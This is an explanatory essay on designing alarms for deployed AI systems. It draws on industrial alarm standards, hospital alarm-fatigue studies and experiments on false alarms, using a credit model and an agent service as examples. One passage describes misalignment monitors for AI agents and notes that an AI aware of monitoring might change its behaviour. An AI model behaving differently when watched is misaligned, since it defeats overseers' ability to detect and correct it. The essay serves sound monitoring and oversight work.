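# Alarms That Keep Firing When Nothing Can Be Done: Designing Monitors for Deployed AI Systems

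## What an alarm is for and why some never clear

Organisations usually attach monitors to the AI systems they deploy. A monitor is a program that collects data from the running system and sends a signal when the data differ from what the organisation expects. An alarm is a signal that goes to a person who has to act on it. Chemical plants and telephone networks have used alarms for decades, and their engineers have long recorded cases where alarms repeat for days, or stay lit for years, while nobody acts. Teams that run machine-learning models are now recording similar cases.

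A lender uses a model to score loan applications. Every morning a program compares the latest applicants with the people in the model's training data and raises an alarm if the two groups differ too much. Engineers call this kind of change over time drift. One Monday the alarm goes off, and it goes off again every morning for a month. The usual fix is to retrain the model on recent loans, but that requires labels, which in this case are records of who repaid. The lender won't have those for this month's loans for about a year, so each morning the analyst on duty can only read the alarm and close it.

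This can happen even when the applicants have not changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on a public dataset of adults' incomes, drawing each day's batch at random from the reference data so that there was no drift. One detector tested was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. PSI sorts the values of a feature (one input column, such as age) into bins, here ten with equal shares. For each bin, it multiplies the difference between the day's share and the reference share by the logarithm of their ratio, then adds up the results. A total above 0.2, the standard industry setting, raises an alarm. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days.

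This is less surprising given how few records fall in each bin. With 50 records, each bin should hold five. A bin that by chance holds two adds 0.055 to the total, and one that holds nine adds 0.047, so two such bins use up half the allowance. At 250 records a day, the false alarms nearly vanished. A different detector, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, averaged less than one false alarm a month even at 50 records a day. The text of Singh's paper reports that a correction for multiple tests cut false alarms substantially, but the appendix tables show identical counts with and without it. The PSI result does not depend on that correction.

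### The response is part of the definition

The widely used standard on plant alarms is *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), or ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for control engineers. It defines an alarm as an audible or visible sign that informs the operator of an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats this definition. An abnormal condition, even a quite worrying one, falls outside the definition if the operator can do nothing about it or has no time to act.

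Telephone engineers slowly came to the same view. *A YANG Data Model for Alarm Management* (Vallin and Björklund, 2019), an internet standard for alarms from network equipment, compares the older and newer definitions. The telecom standard X.733 defined an alarm as a notification of an event, which might or might not be an error. Version 12 of the specification for mobile networks described an alarm as an abnormal condition, and by version 15 the condition had to require an operator to act.

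Dunn and Sands, who co-chair the ISA committee on alarms, write in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems* that if there were no operator, there would be no alarms. They measure what is at stake in an alarm by the difference between what happens if the operator responds and if the operator does not. By that measure, the analyst's thirty mornings were worth nothing, whatever was happening among the applicants.

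An alarm reaches someone without their having to check for it, and it requires them to act. Monitors also produce other kinds of output. A flag marks a single case, such as one loan application or one chat session, and may sit in a database without anyone being told. A log entry records an event for later investigation. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), an international standard, lists the log as an additional function, separate from the main function of notifying operators. A dashboard reading is a number that people see when they choose to look.

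Dunn and Sands use "alert" only for a condition that operators should know about but need not act on, and they want alerts on a separate list. Software engineers use the word for nearly everything, including a signal that wakes a colleague at night. That signal is an alarm in ISA's sense, and more specifically a page, which is an alarm that interrupts its responder immediately.

Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*, an interview with Sands, gives a historical reason why so many alarms carry only information. On the old analogue panels, every alarm needed its own window, and windows were expensive, so engineers had to be selective. Digital control systems came with high, low and deviation alarms available on every measurement, and control rooms went from 60 alarms to 6,000. Drift checks are at least as easy to multiply, since one setting can put a check on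 every column of a table. Plants now hold a review, called rationalization, in which they must justify each alarm.

### What monitors on AI systems watch

The simplest monitors on an AI system are the ones any web service has, which track whether the system is up, how fast it answers, how often it returns an error and how busy its processors are. Their alarms usually have an obvious response, such as restarting a server or restoring the previous version. These monitors also miss many problems, because a model can answer quickly without returning an error and still be wrong.

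Other monitors therefore check the model's inputs and outputs. Input checks catch missing values, stale data, or a column that has silently switched from dollars to cents. Output checks depend on the product. For a chatbot, they might test whether an answer is relevant, abusive, or faithful to the documents it draws on.

Drift monitors compare populations of cases instead of single ones. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on monitoring, distinguishes three forms of drift. In the definitions below, X is a model's inputs, Ŷ is its predictions and Y is the actual outcomes. Feature drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, as when more young people apply for loans. Prediction drift is a change in P(Ŷ), the distribution of the predictions, as when the model turns down more people than it used to. Concept drift is a change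 in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and outcomes, as when applicants who look the same on paper repay less often than before.

Feature and prediction drift may be benign, but concept drift usually makes the model worse. It is also the hardest to detect, because detecting it directly requires labels. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the lack of good labels among the main barriers to checking that a deployed system still works. The lender's morning alarm monitors P(X), for which data arrive daily, but the losses would come from a change in P(Y | X).

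AI agents need a further kind of monitor. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and its final answer may not show how it got there. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists problems such as endless loops, invalid tool calls, half-finished tasks, and correct answers reached through an unsafe action. A monitor can catch these only by reading the record of the steps. A monitor that looks for an agent acting against the intentions of its developer or user is called a misalignment monitor. Silence from this kind of monitor is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than silence from a pump's alarm because, as Rao and colleagues note, an AI system that is aware of the monitoring might change its behaviour.

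Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software does most of the detecting, while people still do much of the investigating and responding. They also found little evidence that the monitors work. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine tested theirs in live production. A monitor with no planned response is not yet an alarm by ISA's definition, but a participant at one of the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

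### Four alarms with nothing to do

Several quite different states of affairs could have left the lender's analyst with nothing useful to do.

The alarm may have been false. In that case, the applicants have not changed, and random variation triggered the detector, as it did with PSI in Singh's simulation.

Or the alarm was correct and the applicants really are different, but the change is harmless because the model scores the new ones just as well. Industrial plants have similar alarms. Dunn and Sands cite a survey of alarms that had stayed on for more than a day, in which about 30 percent came from equipment that was off because nobody needed it. A typical one correctly reported that a pump was not running.

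An alarm can also report a real problem that someone is already handling. In a worked example by Vallin and Björklund, a network link goes down, and ten seconds later an operator acknowledges the alarm with a ticket number and a note promising to investigate. The alarm stays active because the link is still down, but it is of no further use to anyone until somebody repairs the link.

The worst case is a correct alarm about a harmful change that the person who receives it cannot fix. Suppose the biggest employer in the lender's region has closed, and borrowers now default more often than earlier borrowers with the same stated income. The model keeps approving them. Retraining has to wait for labels. Suspending the model would stop the losses, but an analyst on the morning shift doesn't have the authority to stop the bank's lending.

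The analyst cannot tell from the alarm alone which of these is happening. Leest and colleagues give the example of an online shop where a drop in page visits by younger users sets off a drift alarm. The cause could be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, in which case the analyst can wait. It could also be a competitor's flash sale, which would call for retraining, or a silent change in the data format, which somebody would have to repair. The analyst can identify the cause only with evidence from outside the alarm, such as error logs and the marketing calendar, and gathering it takes a proper diagnosis.

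A team loses very little by silencing a false alarm, a harmless one, or one that a colleague is already working on, provided that the silence ends when circumstances change. Silencing an alarm about real harm because it has no remedy does more damage. The defaults continue, and the lender loses what may be its only early sign of them. Teams are likely to make this mistake out of habit. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes teams that ignore or disable their monitors after too many alarms with no action attached, which is one form of alarm fatigue.

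The ISA-18.2 definition shows that the lender's alarm has gone to the wrong person, but it gives no reason to delete the alarm. The analyst can't fix the problem, but a manager could tighten the lending limits the same day. A strict reader of the standard might still object that a condition without an operator action should be listed as an alert instead of an alarm. In the Control Global interview, Sands applies that reasoning to equipment that an automatic safety system has shut down. If the operator can prevent nothing further, the shutdown may produce a message instead of an alarm. That seems right for a plant, because the safety system has already dealt with the danger. The lender has no such system, and every approval adds to the losses.

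### Standing, chattering and flooding

Engineers also sort troublesome alarms by their pattern over time, regardless of whether they are true. A standing alarm, or stale alarm, stays active for a long time. Dunn and Sands set the threshold at 24 hours and mention reports of alarms that had been on for 13 years. Some standing alarms belong to equipment that the plant removed years ago.

A chattering alarm switches rapidly between alarm and normal. The usual measure counts repeats within a short interval, often 60 seconds, and plants have reported more than 100,000 a day. Dunn and Sands remark that an operator who acknowledges an alarm with their back to the console is probably dealing with a chattering alarm.

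In a flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, though every one may be true. The consultancy exida gives the example of ten or more alarms in ten minutes. *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), warns that operators then miss or ignore important alarms. Vallin and Björklund report an industry guideline that more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major fault will very likely make the operator abandon the alarm system.

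A credit model can produce all three patterns, but more slowly. If an overnight job fails and fills every column with blanks, the analyst gets a flood of alarms in the morning, all from a single cause. At 150 records a day, Singh's PSI detector raised false alarms on about 12 of the 30 days. This amounts to chattering, although a test for repeats within 60 seconds would never detect it.

The alarm that fires every morning for a month is harder to classify, because the number of alarms depends on the software. If each morning's result is a new message, the analyst has had thirty alarms. Vallin and Björklund treat an alarm as a state of the thing monitored, so repeated notifications update one entry. By their definition, the analyst has had one alarm, now a month old. The second count is more informative because it shows the alarm's age, which thirty separate messages obscure.

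Vallin and Björklund distinguish between clearing an alarm and closing it, which helps explain why some alarms never clear. An operator can close an alarm to record that it needs no more attention, but only the monitoring equipment can clear it, and only once the condition has gone. The lender's monitor compares each day's applicants with a fixed sample of past applicants. If the applicants have changed for good, the comparison will fail every day, however often the analyst closes the alarm, until somebody changes the reference sample or the alarm itself. Retraining the model would not stop the alarm if the old sample stayed in place.

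### Two invented systems

Two invented systems make the arithmetic of alarms easier to follow.

This example uses the lender's credit model, with some numbers added. The model has 50 input features, including income, age and the size of the loan. A monitor checks each feature once a day against a fixed reference sample, which makes 1,500 checks in a 30-day month. Labels arrive about a year after each loan.

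The agent service runs AI agents that complete one million sessions a day. A session is one task, from the user's instruction to the agent's last step. When a session ends, a misalignment monitor reads the record and flags it or lets it pass. The base rate is the share of sessions in which an agent acted against its developer's or user's intentions. It is unknown but presumably very small.

At this scale, a monitor that flags one session in a thousand produces 1,000 flags a day, or about 42 an hour. Dunn and Sands say a plant operator can manage at most about 12 alarms an hour, and that more than 30 is very likely too demanding. If every flag became an alarm, the agent service would need four people on duty around the clock to keep each person under 12 an hour.

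## How people respond to alarms they cannot act on

Intensive-care nurses hear more than 12 alarms an hour, the most a plant operator can manage. Bedside monitors sound an alarm whenever a heart rate, blood pressure or other measurement leaves its set range, and most of these alarms need no action. Much of the evidence on how useless alarms affect people therefore comes from hospitals, and most of the rest from psychology laboratories.

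### How many hospital alarms need action

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of five adult intensive care units in San Francisco throughout March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month, and the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would have heard about 16 an hour.

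Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 audible heart-rhythm alarms against the stored recordings and found that 88.8 percent were false. One patient accounted for 45 percent of the alarms they checked. That patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads, so the software kept missing beats. Because so many of the alarms came from one patient, the 88.8 percent figure is a poor guide to how often alarms are false for a typical patient, though it fairly describes what staff heard that month.

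Another patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, that never went away. The monitor raised 15,296 alarms for the fibrillation and another 15,433 for a high heart rate, because the patient's heart was beating 130 to 135 times a minute and the limit was 130. Over a six-day stay, this came to 211 alarms an hour. The lender's drift alarm, with its fixed reference sample, has the same fault. The patient's nurse could easily have raised the limit to 150 and turned the fibrillation alarm into a silent message, but left both settings alone.

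Even a true alarm may need no treatment. The monitors reported ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill, 3,861 times. Only 502 of those alarms (13 percent) were true, and 334 of the true ones came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the remaining 168 episodes, 12 reached 30 seconds, the point at which the treatment guideline recommends drugs. Those 12 made up about 0.3 percent of all the alarms. All were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

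Published figures for the share of useful alarms vary widely. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, cite earlier research that put the share of actionable intensive-care alarms at less than 23 percent. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review, reports that up to 85 to 99 percent of alarms are false or clinically insignificant. Much of the variation comes from what researchers chose to count.

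In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) applied two standards to the same alarms in a children's hospital. They called an alarm valid if it described the patient's state correctly, and actionable if it was valid and also led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. In intensive care, 75.6 percent of alarms were valid and 12.9 percent were actionable. On an ordinary ward, the figures were 38.9 percent and 1.0 percent. The gap was widest for heart-rate alarms in intensive care, where 95.4 percent were valid and 1.0 percent were actionable.

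Researchers also disagree about what counts as an action. Klopfenstein and colleagues require an intervention, within a set time, to counter a decline in the patient's condition. They don't count examining the patient, changing the alarm limits or putting a slipped sensor back. In a week-long count in a children's intensive care unit, reported in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, Lawless asked whether each alarm changed the patient's therapy. Of 2,176 alarms, 5.5 percent did and 68 percent were false. Staff had set off the other 26.5 percent while handling the patient or the equipment. Some of those alarms may have been accurate, and a study without a separate category for them would have to count them as true or false.

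The type of device also matters. An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate, and it usually sounds an alarm because the infusion has stopped or cannot start. Glover, Vitoux and colleagues (2018), who work for the pump maker B. Braun, describe most pump alarms as actionable in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms*. Their definition is broad because it includes any alarm that keeps sounding until someone deals with it, but someone does have to replace an empty drug bag.

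The share of alarms that are false can change even within one unit. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observed an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after a series of staff workshops. That share fell from 79.5 to 48.9 percent. But the number of true alarms rose from 141 to 262. Better-fitted electrodes are unlikely to explain that rise, so the patients or the observers' judgements had probably changed as well.

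A team that monitors an AI system also has to decide whether to count valid alarms or actionable ones before it quotes a figure. The lender's drift alarm is valid every morning that the applicants differ from the old sample, even though no one can act on it.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

A hospital cannot easily vary the share of true alarms to see what its nurses do. Psychologists can do this with volunteers.

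The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran a long series of experiments on false alarms, which he described in his book *Cry Wolf*. He threatened participants with an electric shock and studied their fear and what they did to protect themselves. In one arrangement, the shock was preceded by three successive warnings, A, B and C. Participants could take protective action at any point during the three minutes they were given, and most of those who acted did so as soon as Warning A began. Breznitz thought the timing of this decision might explain how fear and protective behaviour are connected, so in his next experiment he used instructions to change the timing.

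In Breznitz's experiment, few people who did not act on Warning A acted later. This matters for alarm design because many systems repeat an ignored alarm, or send it again in a more urgent form, on the assumption that people will reconsider. The experiment involved electric shocks, so its result may not apply to drift alarms, and a louder second alarm may reach someone who never noticed the first.

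Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how often people respond to alarms when they know that many are false. They gave 138 students a task that demanded concentration and hand control, and interrupted it with alarms from aircraft cockpits. The share of true alarms was 25, 50 or 75 percent. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other students answered either all of the alarms or none.

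Probability matching looks reasonable, but it is usually a poor strategy. Let p be the share of alarms that are true, c the cost of responding to one, and L the loss that a response prevents when the alarm is true. On average a response is worth making when

p × L > c.

If the alarms all look alike, this inequality holds for every one of them or for none. The best policy is therefore to answer them all or ignore them all, but only a tenth of the students did so. Suppose p is 0.25 and a needless response is as bad as a missed alarm. A student who answers a random quarter of the alarms is right in 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5 percent of cases, while a student who ignores every alarm is right in 75 percent. If missing a true alarm is much worse than a needless response, the best policy is to answer every alarm, and the student who matches probabilities still misses three true alarms in four.

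If reviewers at the agent service behaved like these students, and one flag in ten was true, they would open 100 of the day's 1,000 flags. If they chose those flags at random, they would find about 10 of the 100 real cases.

Real alarms differ, and people make some use of the differences. In the doctoral dissertation *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) found that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had modest effects on how often, how quickly and how accurately students responded. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, studied how the share of true warnings affects response time. Bonafide and colleagues cite this experiment alongside the one by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton as evidence that people quickly learn to slow down, or stop responding, when most alarms are false.

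Small differences in reliability may be enough to change how people respond to alarms. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a controlled experiment in which participants received recommendations to salt roads before bad weather. In the comparison condition, 29 of 45 recommendations were false alarms. Participants who instead received 56 recommendations, 38 of them false, followed the advice less often and trusted it less. They also made worse decisions, so they earned less in the game. The effect was moderate, but the share of true warnings had only dropped from 36 to 32 percent. Someone weighing the expected loss against the cost of salting would have little apparent reason to respond very differently to that change. The participants may have been reacting to the number of false alarms they remembered.

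People who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as before, according to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note on public warnings. Repeated false alarms are more harmful. Mackie notes that when a hazard has a high false-alarm ratio, warnings about it become less effective over time at getting people to act early.

These experiments are about what people do when an alarm sounds. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer called this compliance, and called what people do while the alarm is silent reliance. A person who relies on an alarm leaves the equipment alone until the alarm goes off. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed events to reduce reliance, so a person can easily comply too little and rely too much. The lender's analyst may close the drift alarm unread every morning, and still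 take the first quiet morning as proof that the applicants are back to normal, when the overnight check may have failed to run.

The experiments also leave out true alarms that people can do nothing about. The lender's analyst cannot prevent any loss, so L is zero and responding wastes effort even when p is 1. If this reasoning is right, people will learn to ignore such alarms as they do false ones, though the experiments do not test this directly.

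### Response times on real wards

Bonafide and colleagues looked for the same effect among nurses. They mounted up to six small cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. The monitors raised 5,070 alarms in that time. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window or door. They also counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the two hours before it. The comparison included 647 alarms.

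| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, median minutes | Intensive care, modelled minutes | Ward, median minutes | Ward, modelled minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold. On the ward, the median hardly changed and was lowest for the patients with the largest number of useless alarms, but the slowest responses took longer. Nurses there responded to three quarters of new alarms within 17.8 minutes when there had been few recent alarms, and within 57.6 minutes when there had been 80 or more. The groups with the most alarms were small (27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward), and the statistical model could not reliably separate them from the middle groups.

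This is decent evidence that nurses respond more slowly to patients whose monitors have often sounded when no action was needed, but much weaker evidence about why. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledge that their study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, and they describe their result only as consistent with alarm fatigue.

A later, larger study at the same hospital used 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses on a medical unit. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the monitors raised 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, and that nurses took an average of 10.4 minutes to respond. The hospital's own summary, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, puts the average at seven minutes. The average response time for actionable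 alarms was under one minute.

According to the hospital's summary, nurses responded faster if they had less than a year's experience, if they had only one patient, or if the child's family was away. They responded fastest to alarms about lethal heart rhythms, and they slowed a little with every hour of the shift. The summary does not list the number of recent useless alarms among the factors, although that was the main finding of the earlier study. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* attributes the slower responses late in the shift to chronic alarm fatigue. That may be right, but ordinary tiredness after a long shift could also explain them.

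### Desensitization, discounting and overload

"Alarm fatigue" means responding to alarms slowly, weakly or not at all. At least three processes could produce this result, and they call for different remedies.

One response is desensitization, in which people barely notice an alarm after hearing it many times. Drew and colleagues describe a hospital patient whose heart stopped after the monitor had repeatedly signalled a low heart rate, a case reported in the press in 2010. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators called this a sign of alarm fatigue. It sounds like desensitization, although staff who had been too busy to listen might also have said they didn't remember the alarms.

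Another response is discounting, in which the person notices the alarm but judges, often correctly, that it probably means nothing. The students who matched their response rate to the share of true alarms were discounting, though not very skilfully.

With overload, the person may trust the alarm and want to respond, but has too many other things to do.

These processes should leave different traces:

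| Situation | Desensitization | Discounting | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare urgent alarm sounds among many useless ones | Slow response | Fast response, if the person can tell it apart | Slow response when the person is busy |
| Useless alarms come from a different patient or system | Slower response | Little change | Slower response, if those alarms take up time |
| The person learns that the cause of the false alarms is gone | Gradual recovery | Immediate recovery | Recovery only as the workload falls |
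| More staff come on duty | Little change | Little change | Faster response |

Nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute, which supports the discounting explanation. If they had stopped hearing alarms, or had been too busy to leave other patients, they should have been slow to respond to the important ones as well. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia concludes that its nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. They probably drew on what they knew of each child, because in the 2015 study the text message on a nurse's phone gave only a room number and the word "monitor". Fierce Healthcare also reports that nurses were faster if they had previously responded to an alarm that needed intervention. This is how someone who discounts alarms on the evidence would behave, because one real emergency is a good reason to take the next alarm more seriously.

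This result calls for caution because it rests on at most 50 alarms and because the definition of an actionable alarm may have helped to produce it. The 2015 study counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment, so the same alarm might count if a nurse arrived within a minute and found a child's oxygen level still low, but not if the nurse took ten minutes and the level had recovered. The researchers could also count alarms that staff missed but should have acted on, which reduces the problem but depends on the researchers spotting every such case on video. The distinctive alarms for lethal rhythms may also explain some of the speed.

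The slowdown in the 2015 study could reflect either desensitization or discounting. The researchers counted useless alarms from the same patient, and a patient whose monitor has been wrong 80 times in two hours will probably set off another false alarm. A nurse could therefore respond slowly because she discounts that patient's alarms or because she is desensitized to alarms in general. A better test would measure how quickly she responds to a second patient, whose monitor has been quiet, since only a desensitized nurse would be slow there too. Bonafide and colleagues filmed two patients of the same nurse at the same time on only three occasions.

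The advantage of first-year nurses is just as ambiguous. After years of exposure, the others may notice alarms less, or they may have learned which ones can wait.

Nurses describe a mixture of causes. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund et al., 2026) reviewed 13 studies in which nurses reported sensory overload, indifference to repeated alarms and distrust of their equipment. In one study, 93 percent said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review included studies regardless of quality, and most of its findings are nurses' own accounts. These accounts are good evidence that nurses find the alarms exhausting but weaker evidence about causes, because a nurse who does not respond to an alarm may not know whether they failed to hear it or thought it unimportant.

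On balance, discounting explains the most. It fits the laboratory results, the fast responses to actionable alarms, and Mackie's point that people forgive a false alarm once they understand it. But the discounting is not fully rational. Most students in the experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton would have done better with a simple rule, and the people in the road-salting game lost money.

The lender's analyst is almost certainly discounting the alarms. One each morning is too few to overload anyone or to become background noise. Over thirty mornings, the analyst has correctly learned that reading the alarm changes nothing. The danger comes on the thirty-first morning, when a column of incomes arrives in the wrong currency and sets off an alarm with the same wording. Unlike the nurses, who could use what they knew about the child in the bed, the analyst has only the alarm itself and a month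 of experience in favor of closing it.

Deleting useless alarms may achieve less than teams hope. Fewer alarms would directly relieve overload, but people would stop discounting alarms only if the remaining ones were more often worth answering and people came to know it. Klopfenstein and colleagues say it is unknown whether cutting non-actionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue. A validated questionnaire now exists to measure alarm fatigue, but when they wrote, no study had used it to test a remedy.

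### Too many alarms at once

Overload is easier to produce in an experiment than long-term fatigue. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after three mannequins, one of them on a monitor, in a simulated ward. They also had other tasks, such as calling the pharmacy and giving pain medicine. Half of them worked with the monitor's default settings and received 18 alarms. The other half received 11, because the researchers had removed seven alarms that needed no action. Participants addressed 68.9 percent of the alarms under the default settings and 86.7 percent under the modified ones. The group with fewer alarms also rated its workload lower.

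Those percentages make the quieter setting look better than it may have been. Participants addressed about 12 of 18 alarms (68.9 percent) with the default settings and between nine and ten of 11 (86.7 percent) with the modified settings, so the group with more alarms dealt with more of them. Both groups received the same eight actionable alarms, and the group with 18 could have answered all eight and skipped only useless ones. The error rates are stronger evidence for the modified settings. Participants incorrectly handled 9.5 percent of the alarms they addressed with the default settings, against 2.6 percent with the modified settings. Eighteen alarms in one short session are too few to desensitize an experienced nurse, so the extra work is the more likely cause of the additional errors.

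On hospital wards, responding to alarms takes time away from the care that alarms are supposed to support. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that intensive-care nurses spend 35 percent of their working time responding to alarms. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* describes a neonatal unit where nurses were already in the room for 35 percent of critical alarms, many of which they had probably caused by handling the infant.

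The best-known industrial case of overload is the explosion at the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales in 1994. The plant had been in trouble for hours, and in the last minutes before the explosion, alarms reached the control room faster than the operators could work through them. That overload is enough to explain why they failed to find the fault in time, even if months of false alarms had not weakened their trust in the system. Operators who trusted every alarm would still have had to read each one, decide how urgent it was and work out how it related to the rest while new ones kept arriving.

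Better detectors would not have solved this, because the time available for each alarm shrinks as others arrive, even if all of them are true. A flood of alarms can therefore be impossible to act on even if an operator could easily handle each one alone.

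## Deciding whether a signal should be an alarm

The simplest way to protect people from useless alarms is not to create them. Plants that follow ISA-18.2 try to screen out useless alarms through rationalization, before they reach an operator.

The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 is still in force. ISA has announced work on a third revision, but its standards news, which runs into 2026, lists no replacement. The international counterpart, IEC 62682, is in its second edition, from 2022. IEC describes the changes from the 2014 edition as minor and based on ISA-18.2's 2016 text, so a team could work from either standard.

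Rationalization is one of ten stages in the alarm life cycle. A plant begins with an alarm philosophy, a document that sets its rules for alarms and names who is responsible for them. In the identification stage, engineers collect candidate alarms from sources such as safety studies and incident investigations. In rationalization, they decide which candidates to keep, then move on to detailed design, implementation, operation and maintenance. Meanwhile, staff measure how the alarms perform, approve any changes and audit the whole system. A diagram in ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) connects these stages in loops, so that poor monitoring results can lead to a repair or a proposed change, and an audit can lead to a new philosophy.

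The lender's 50 drift checks went into operation without going through most of these stages, and nobody had to name a response for any check.

### What the review records

*Avoid the Domino Effect*, a Chemical Processing article by Sands and Todd Stauffer of exida, recommends that the review team include people from operations, process control, maintenance and safety. The team checks that each candidate alarm indicates an abnormal condition, that an operator has to act on it, and that no other alarm reports the same condition.

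Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Alarm Management Guidance* (2014), written for the lab's own facilities, has a stricter test for duplicate alarms. An alarm is redundant if the operator already knows about the condition from routine checks or other alarms, or has already taken the right action. By that test, the lender's drift alarm became redundant on its second morning.

If a candidate passes, the team writes a record of it. For an AI system, the record needs at least the cause, the consequence of ignoring the alarm, the response, the time available, the priority and the owner.

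Writing down the possible causes often shows that a signal covers several problems. The lender's drift alarm could mean that the applicants have changed or that a data feed has broken, and different people would have to respond to each.

Teams can easily overstate the consequence. Safety engineers normally consider the worst possible outcome, but Sands told Control Global that the consequence in alarm rationalization is the one the operator can prevent. In the lender's case, there is no consequence that the analyst can prevent.

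The response to an alarm has to be specific. LANL's guidance allows an alarm only where the operator must act on the process itself. This rules out alarms that only inform the operator or prompt a response such as calling someone.

The operator needs enough time to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and finish the response. If there isn't enough time, Sands suggests using faster instruments or setting the alarm closer to normal operation so that it fires earlier. Setting it too close will produce nuisance alarms.

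LANL's rule of thumb is that an operator needs at least five minutes to respond to an alarm. For anything faster, its engineers should install an interlock, which is an automatic action such as closing a valve. If a condition is unlikely to develop within 30 minutes, LANL expects operators to notice it during their normal rounds. That leaves alarms for conditions that develop in roughly 5 to 30 minutes. The upper limit makes sense only where somebody is watching all day, and nobody watches a credit model like that. The lender should instead work out whether anyone would notice the problem during ordinary work before the losses became serious.

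The record for each alarm should name an owner who has the authority to carry out the response, which the lender's analyst did not have. Sands and Stauffer's list of what a plant records about each alarm has no entry for an owner, and a plant hardly needs one because its alarms go to the operator at the console. A company that runs AI models usually has no console, and its data engineers, credit managers and security staff can each fix different things. If the record names no owner, the alarm will probably go to whoever set up the monitor.

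The record remains useful for years because it lets teams look up why an alarm exists. Sands and Stauffer describe teams that are afraid to delete an old alarm because they assume someone had a reason for it. Most of the record's entries can also go into the instructions that responders see when the alarm goes off. exida's *Alarm Response Procedures* lists the potential causes, the consequence of inaction, the action and the allowable time among the typical contents of such instructions.

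### Setting the priority

Responders use priority to decide which alarm to answer first. ISA's *Alarm Identification and Rationalization* (2016) covers three ways to set it. A team can base priority on the consequence and the time allowed for a response, mainly on the consequence, or on fixed rules.

LANL's example criteria rank alarms by severity alone, which can put them in the wrong order. If one problem will cause a disaster tomorrow and another will cause moderate damage in ten minutes, an operator who starts with the more urgent problem could fix both. Starting with the more severe one may allow damage that was easy to avoid.

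Sands describes a matrix that avoids this by combining severity, from minor to catastrophic, with the time to respond, from less than three minutes to more than 30. AI systems often allow more time than that. The matrix below is an illustration of how the lender or the agent service might adapt the method, with longer times:

| Time available | Minor harm | Serious harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
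| Under an hour | Medium | High | High |
| An hour to a day | Low | Medium | High |
| More than a day | Ticket | Ticket | Low |

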